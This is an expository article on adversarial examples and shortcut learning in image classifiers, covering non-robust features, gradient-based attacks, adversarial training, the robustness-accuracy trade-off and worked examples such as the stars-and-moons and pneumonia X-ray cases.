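# Non-robust features, shortcut learning and the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples

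## Image classifiers, test sets and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "ship". Neural networks match people on many standard image classification tests. Yet an attacker can often change a picture so slightly that people still see the same object but the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traced the problem to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) described a wider problem, shortcut learning, in which a network passes the usual test with a rule that fails elsewhere.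 The paper listed sensitivity to invisible changes among the symptoms.

### Training and testing

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters and written θ. Training uses a set of images x and their correct labels y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Standard training adjusts θ in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of unaltered images.

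The image passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The final layer is a simple linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The earlier layers therefore do all the difficult processing, and the last hidden layer produces the numbers that the classifier combines. In this literature, a feature is any function that turns an input into a number, so Ilyas and colleagues treat the entries of the last hidden layer as the features that a network uses.

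A network can have low loss on its training images and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Practitioners therefore split their labelled data at random and keep one part for testing. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the test is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses images that differ systematically from the training data.

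In a toy task, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout (the i.i.d. test). When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the i.i.d. test, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Classifying by shape was the intended solution, but all three rules fit the training data equally well.

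Most of the experiments on adversarial examples use a few public datasets:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, cat, frog and truck.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.
- Restricted ImageNet, the version in the 2019 paper, keeps only part of ImageNet and merges similar classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Robust training on the full dataset was too hard and too costly.

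### The discovery of adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate small changes to a picture. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. This method succeeded on every image they tried. They altered photographs that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, had classified correctly, and it labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

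The direction of a change to an image affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the size of the change. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reported that an adversarial example made against one network often fools another, an effect now known as transfer. To measure it, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then made adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of these examples, and a network trained only on the other half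 misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused under 3% errors. Before they were enlarged, the adversarial changes transferred much less, with error rates of 26.2% and 5.9%. The 43% is still hard to attribute to the accidents of one training run, because the two networks shared no training images.

### Budgets and attacks

The perturbation δ is the list of changes an attacker makes to an image's individual pixel values, and a norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in the list. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have.

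Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker move every red, green and blue value up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and moving all of them by eight steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps in every value or of half the range in a single value.

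Within a budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step method, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each value should move to increase the loss, and then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

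xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

If a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, the projection Π returns the nearest point in that region. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. The attack often starts from a random point in the region. The formula shows the ℓ∞ version; for ℓ2, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and lowers the loss for t.

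In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with nearly the same loss, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD.

PGD sometimes overestimates the robustness of networks designed to resist attack. It fails, for instance, when a network's class scores are so large that the correct class gets almost all the probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy then rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, although the network may be easy to fool. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to deal with such cases. AutoAttack combines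 four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. A network passes on an image only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked inputs) than the original papers had reported for all but one, with drops of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Older claims of robustness based on a single attack are therefore somewhat suspect. AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 remains a standard test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example,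 uses it.

### Adversarial training

The main defence that has held up is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part is training, which chooses the parameters θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution (the average is written E). In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates θ on the results as if they were ordinary training images.

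On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after standard training. Adversarial examples made against a standard network transferred poorly to the adversarially trained one, which still classified 86.0% of them correctly.

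In ℓ2 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with standard training was 95.25% accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell to 4.49% under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.25 and to 0% with a budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained network was 90.83% accurate on clean images and was still 70.90% accurate with a budget of 0.5.

Adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones, but the gap has shrunk since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network against perturbations of up to 8/255 scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best standard network scored 99.5% on clean images.

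The test may account for some of the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the AutoAttack images that their best network had misclassified. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can therefore change the class that people see, particularly when the attacked network is robust.

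### Explanations before 2019

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one, yet so densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, that nearly every image is close to one. This would explain how a network can be accurate on a test set and still be fooled by small changes to almost any image, but it does little to explain why two separately trained networks should share the same pockets.

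Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity rather than to scattered pockets. Suppose that a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε·m·n. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when ε is small. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, the shift is about 96m, the same as changing 96 values of average weight from their minimum to their maximum. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less because its contributions largely cancel. Modern networks are not linear overall, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly over short distances because these are easier to train.

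The argument could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that harms one should harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a deep network and a shallow linear classifier. On adversarial examples that both got wrong, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a strongly non-linear network. Linearity is probably part of the explanation, as the success of one-step attacks also suggests. Ilyas and colleagues replied that it cannot be the whole explanation, because some adversarial examples break the linear approximation and less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust.

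Other researchers attributed adversarial examples to finite data. In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed that the boundary between two classes can tilt in directions that the training data leave unconstrained, until it lies very close to the images. They considered this a form of overfitting that better regularisation (penalties that favour simpler rules) might cure. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described a theoretical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the input's dimension.

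Several other groups tried to explain adversarial examples using high-dimensional geometry. For certain data distributions, any boundary between classes provably passes close to a large share of all inputs. If real images followed such a distribution, every classifier that makes some errors would have an error near almost every image, however it was trained. Adversarial training provides some evidence against this explanation for real images, because it produces moderately robust networks on standard datasets.

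According to Ilyas and colleagues, this earlier work generally treated adversarial examples as aberrations arising from high-dimensional space or from chance fluctuations in the training set. On that view, researchers could pursue robustness separately from accuracy. The description fits the linear account least well, since Goodfellow and colleagues had already attributed the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to weights that different networks learn because they generalise. But they did not ask what those weights respond to in the images. Standard training teaches a network to use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. An imperceptible change that makes a network label a dog as a cat may therefore exploit a flaw in the network, or it may add a pattern that really does distinguish the cats in the dataset from the dogs.

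## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

To decide whether a perturbation exploits a flaw in the network or a real pattern in the data, we need a definition that refers only to the data and the changes an attacker may make. Ilyas and colleagues based their definition on correlation and stated it for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, though it extends to more.

### The definitions

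Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature f so that its value f(x) has mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it count as ten times more useful.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so its average measures how closely the feature follows the label. If the two classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient and cannot exceed 1. A feature with a negative correlation becomes useful once its sign is reversed.

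A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest value any of them can produce. The attacker knows the label and chooses a separate δ for each input.

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make its average correlation with the label negative. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives a multi-class version, in which a feature for one class is non-robust if the attack makes it correlate with a different class.

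With two classes, a classifier needs only one weighted sum of its features. It adds a constant b and returns the sign of the total. With w for each feature's weight, the simplest training loss is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ]

When the classes are equally common, the constant drops out and the loss is minus the sum of each feature's weight times its usefulness. Since nothing else about a feature affects the loss, standard training treats two equally useful features alike, even if a tiny change to the image reverses one of them. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but standard training also computes it on unperturbed images, so it doesn't account for what an attacker could do.

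Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack. For a classifier with a single feature, the average in the loss becomes the feature's usefulness under attack, so any positive weight on a non-robust feature increases the loss. With several features, the attacker must use the same perturbation against all of them. If two features respond to it in opposite ways, their changes can cancel out, and adversarial training may keep both because it penalises non-robust combinations of features rather than individual features.

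### One strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced a model simple enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

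The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03y. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. This changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the average's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker can only move the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

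| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.949 | −0.949 |

The strong coordinate already has mean zero and variance one, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attack subtracts 0.06. The average has a variance of 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001 across both classes. Dividing its mean of 0.03 by the standard deviation, 0.0316, gives a usefulness of 0.949.

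The average is therefore a useful but non-robust feature, and it predicts the label better than the strong coordinate does. Tsipras and colleagues analysed the case where the weak coordinates have a mean of at least 0.04 (the threshold for 10,000 of them) and the attack budget is at least twice that mean. They proved that a standard linear classifier is then more than 99% accurate on clean inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training gives every weak coordinate a weight of zero, because the attack takes away more than the coordinate contributes on average. The resulting classifier uses only the strong coordinate and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The model also offers a possible explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Classifiers trained on separate samples all rely on the same weak coordinates, so the same shift fools them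 all.

To see whether real images behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate fives from sevens in MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. On the training images, standard training gave 98.38% accuracy, which fell to 13.69% under attack. Adversarial training gave 94.05%, and 76.05% under attack. The adversarially trained classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget. When the researchers removed the weakly correlated pixels and used standard training, the classifier was even more robust. The theoretical model therefore describes linear classifiers on an easy task quite well. In a deep network, the features are not single pixels, so researchers can't remove the weak ones as directly.

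### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

In this model, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. After the attack, the weak coordinates of a +1 input have the same distribution as those of a clean −1 input. An attacked +1 input with a correct strong coordinate therefore looks the same as a clean −1 input with a misleading one, so a classifier that labels the clean input correctly must mislabel the attacked one.

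Let p be the probability that the strong coordinate is correct. Let a be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs with a correct strong coordinate, and b its error rate on clean inputs with a misleading one. Then:

- clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b
- accuracy under attack = (1 − p)·a + p·b

The attacked accuracy follows because the classifier treats each attacked input as a clean input of the other class, so it is right only where it would have misclassified that clean input. Since p is at least one half, the attacked accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% attacked accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. This limit comes from the distribution itself, so more training data would not raise it.

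*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force because, after the attack, the weak coordinates typically favour the opposite label by odds of about e¹⁸ to 1, while a correct strong coordinate favours the original label by only 19 to 1. Under the distribution, the combined odds are roughly 3.5 million to 1 for the opposite label. The original label remains correct only if something outside the distribution decides it, such as people who do not notice the weak coordinates.

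Theoretical work on other distributions has found the same tension. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best possible robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and finds a trade-off that grows when some classes are rarer than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

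The trade-off disappears if the attacker's budget is small enough. When the attacker can move each weak coordinate by only 0.01, the average is still 97.7% accurate under attack, which is better than the strong coordinate. The trade-off also disappears if a robust feature is always right, because with p = 1 the bound no longer restricts anything. Ilyas and colleagues drew a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists, but standard training finds a non-robust one. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) analyses a related case, where the data vary in only a few of many dimensions. Weights on the other dimensions don't affect clean accuracy, so gradient descent can settle on a classifier that is easy to attack even though a robust one would be just as accurate.

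Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is also avoidable on real images. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible input is perfectly accurate against any perturbation up to size r. They measured these distances in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual maximum perturbation of 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

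This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from the Tsipras model would pass the same test even though the trade-off provably holds in that model. With 10,000 noisy coordinates, any two examples in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one coordinate, while the perturbation budget is only 0.06. Large distances between sampled images therefore do not show that the underlying classes are separated, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

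Their experiments provide better support for the view that training methods cause part of the loss. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding dropout (switching off random units during training) raised the network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. These gains are compatible with a trade-off fixed by the data, since a badly trained network can improve both accuracies before it reaches the limit.

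Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, considered classifiers flexible enough to represent any decision boundary. They proved that the distance between the boundaries of the best robust classifier and the most accurate one is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. By contrast, they describe the Tsipras result as one about linear classifiers, but the bound derived above covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because a small distance between boundaries can still mean a large difference in accuracy. In the Tsipras model, 99.87% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the boundary where the average equals zero, so moving that boundary by 0.06 relabels almost an entire class. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have a continuous density, which a coordinate with only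 two possible values lacks.

### Two Gaussian classes

The Tsipras model shows that a useful feature can be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues used another model to describe where the fragility comes from. In their model, inputs with label y have a normal distribution with mean y·μ and covariance matrix Σ, which can be treated as a list of each coordinate's variance. Training estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. The classifier then labels x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, a score that weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

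Suppose two coordinates have mean (1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01. The classifier gives the wide coordinate a weight of 1 and the narrow one a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20. For the class +1, the mean score is 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate. If an attacker shifts the narrow coordinate by −0.4, the mean score falls by 8 to −3, and accuracy falls to 9.0%. Shifting the wide coordinate by −0.4 would only lower the mean score to 4.6.

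**Vulnerability as a mismatch of two metrics.** The attacker's ℓ2 norm counts a change of 0.4 the same in either coordinate. The classifier in effect measures changes in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), so 0.4 is a small change in the wide coordinate, at 0.4 standard deviations, and a huge one in the narrow coordinate, at 4. Ilyas and colleagues proved that this mismatch determines how much damage an attacker can do. In their theorem the attacker pays a penalty for larger perturbations, at a rate C, and the attack raises the loss by

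tr[ (I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where I is the identity matrix, d is the number of coordinates and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A coordinate with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1. With C = 200, the wide coordinate contributes about 0.01 and the narrow one 3. If both had a variance of 0.505, which keeps the total the same, they would contribute only 0.04 together. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all variances are equal and the two metrics agree up to scale.

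**What robust training learns.** When the training loss includes the attack, the estimated mean is still the true mean, but the estimated covariance changes to

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

As the budget grows, λ shrinks, which adds more of the identity matrix and makes the variances more alike. To make the problem solvable, the proof limits the average size of the perturbations across inputs instead of limiting each one separately. With a budget of 0.4 in the example, the learned variances are about 1.33 and 0.22, and the weights are about 0.75 and 0.91. The robust classifier treats the narrow coordinate as much noisier than it is. Shifting that coordinate by −0.4 now lowers the mean score only from 0.94 to 0.57. Accuracy under this attack rises from 9% to about 77%, but clean accuracy drops from 98.7% to 89%. Ilyas and colleagues therefore interpret adversarial training as imposing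 a prior, a preference set before seeing any data, for features that fit the attacker's metric.

The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. In the example, the angle between this gradient and the line between the two class means is about 76° after standard training and about 39° after robust training. By the general theorem, robust training also gives a smaller worst-case angle over all possible means, which in this example falls from about 79° to 46°. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but it offers a possible explanation for why Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

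### Problems with the definition

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbations allowed. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed this with the Tsipras model by switching to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong coordinate from 1 to −1, and its usefulness under attack falls from 0.90 to −1.10. Spread over 10,000 weak coordinates, the same budget moves their average by only 0.0002, so the average keeps a usefulness of about 0.94. This reverses which of the two features is robust. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can do better than random guessing when its robustness is averaged over these ℓ1 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks large enough to reverse the weak coordinates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks they trained against several kinds of attack usually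 had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against one.

Whether a feature is robust also depends on the size of the budget. The average in the Tsipras model is robust for ℓ∞ budgets below 0.03 and non-robust for those above. Ranking features by usefulness under attack can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. With a budget of 0.01, the strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.89 and the average 0.63, although the average is right more often (97.7% versus 95%). Usefulness is measured by correlation, which depends on a feature's distance from zero as well as its sign, while accuracy depends only on the sign.

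The definition does not mention human perception either. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features incomprehensible to people, but this is a separate claim about images that does not follow from the formulas. A robust feature can also differ from the features people use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined an MNIST network proven to classify 87% of test images correctly under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered digits by hand until people saw a different digit. The network's labels matched theirs on only 12% of these images. It relied on what the paper calls overly robust features, which predict the labels in the dataset but stay constant when the digit itself changes. A better distance measure would avoid this, but the paper proves that finding one that always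 agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a more basic problem. For a linear feature with weights a, usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖⁎ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first part is ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖⁎ measures how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the weighted sum aᵀx, and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of that sum over the data. Goh applied this to trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the directions in which the images vary independently (their singular vectors) as features. Features made of fine detail were less robust and less useful, and no single direction stood out as useful but non-robust. Goh then built useful, non-robust features in two ways.

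One way to construct a useful, non-robust feature is to add up many fragile features that are each nearly useless, with signs chosen to match the label. The average of the weak coordinates is built this way, and it fits what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. Suppose the Tsipras model had another 10,000 coordinates of pure noise. Their average, scaled to variance one, is independent of the label, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.06 can shift it by 6. Adding it to the strong coordinate and rescaling gives a feature whose usefulness is 0.64, falling to −3.65 under attack. This feature meets the definition of useful and non-robust, but all of its predictive power comes from the strong coordinate and nearly all of its fragility comes from the noise.

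Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but replied that their experiments rule out mixtures as the explanation. In one experiment they perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. If the perturbations had changed only the useless part of a mixture, the robust part would still have pointed to the original class. The new network would then have learned to connect the robust part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary test images, but it did not fail. This shows that some non-robust features are predictive in their own right, though the original network may have used mixtures as well.

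Both sides agreed that there was still no definition separating the two cases, and later work has mostly proceeded without one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the 2019 definitions but notes that they do not cover adversarial examples that use no predictive feature. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) needed artificial data in which the robust features were known in advance. The paper made the robust features strong signals and the non-robust ones weaker but more numerous, and called this choice "necessarily an approximation".

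## What counts as a shortcut

We can call a feature non-robust if we know only the data distribution and the set of allowed perturbations, but to call a rule a shortcut we also need to know what people wanted the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules, which assign a label to every possible input, by the tests they pass.

### Four nested sets of rules

The taxonomy begins with all possible rules and narrows them three times. Each example below comes from the stars-and-moons task and belongs to the set in its row but not to the set in the next row.

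| Set | What a rule must do to belong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All decision rules | Nothing | Answer "star" if any pixel is white |
| Training solutions | Label the training images correctly | Memorise the training images and guess on new ones |
| I.i.d. test solutions | Also label new images from the same distribution correctly | Classify by location |
| Intended solution | Also work as people intended on o.o.d. tests | Classify by shape |

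A shortcut is a rule that performs well on the training data and on an i.i.d. test set, but not on out-of-distribution data. An i.i.d. test can't expose it, because the pattern the rule uses is also present in the test images.

The network that learned location had three layers of 1,024 units, and every unit in the first layer received every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on 2,000 stars and 2,000 moons, and it scored only 51.0% once the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image, scored 100% on the same test. It averaged its filter responses over the image before classifying, which discarded most information about location.

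The CNN's perfect score does not prove that it learned shape. The test varied the shapes' positions but not their sizes, so a rule based on counting white pixels would also have passed. Exposing that rule would require a test with shapes of different sizes.

### Shortcut opportunities in the data

A dataset offers a shortcut opportunity when something other than the intended feature also predicts the label. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so a network can find most cows by detecting grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-tagging service three photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for the other two photographs, which were taken by the sea.

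The same paper also reports an experiment, which is stronger evidence than three photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from the same cameras and 41.04% of images from nine cameras at other sites. Cropping the images to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new sites. The network clearly failed out of distribution. The experiment doesn't establish which rule it used, because lighting and camera type still varied between sites after cropping removed most of the background.

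A medical case provides better evidence about the rule. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital but 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored the network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it.

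| Test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University (not used in training) | 0.815 |

Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. The network could easily have used this information, since a second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of each hospital's scans. Geirhos and colleagues mention one clue, a metal token that appears on a particular hospital's X-rays, but Zech and colleagues found that many regions of a scan helped to identify its hospital.

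The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana overstates how much worse the network was at recognising pneumonia there. Its AUC at Indiana was slightly higher than at either training hospital alone, so the shortcut seems mainly to have inflated the combined score. To check the role of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each one. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on the Indiana scans as on the combined test. Making it about ten times as common at one hospital improved performance on the combined test but not on the Indiana scans.

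### How networks combine features

Geirhos and colleagues identify discriminative learning, the usual way to train a classifier, as another source of shortcuts. It favours any feature that separates the classes in the dataset, without requiring the network to learn what a typical member of a class looks like. Elephant skin is part of the object, unlike the grass around a cow, but a network that relies on skin texture alone will label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on a single predictive pixel.

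A network trained to generate images would have to model every variation in the data. According to the same paper, this does not necessarily produce features that work on out-of-distribution tests.

### What makes a good o.o.d. test

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good o.o.d. test:

- **There is a clear shift in distribution.** People may not be able to see it, but a classifier trained to tell the old data from the new can reveal it.
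- **There is a well-defined intended solution.** White noise differs from photographs, but it has no correct label.
- **Most current models struggle.** Many possible tests are uninteresting, and researchers have limited time.

The third condition is about whether a test is worth running, and a test can stop meeting it as models improve. Passing a test can also be misleading. Language models did suspiciously well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language questions meant to require common sense, and it was then found to contain shortcuts of its own.

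A network that fails an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test has often generalised, but in a way nobody intended. For instance, networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar". Geirhos and colleagues also count adversarial attacks as o.o.d. tests that use the worst-case inputs for each model.

### Texture bias

Texture bias is the best-known visual example of a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, such as animal fur or many bottles side by side. The images covered 16 categories, and all four CNNs classified every image correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, including one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

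People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, the figure was 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

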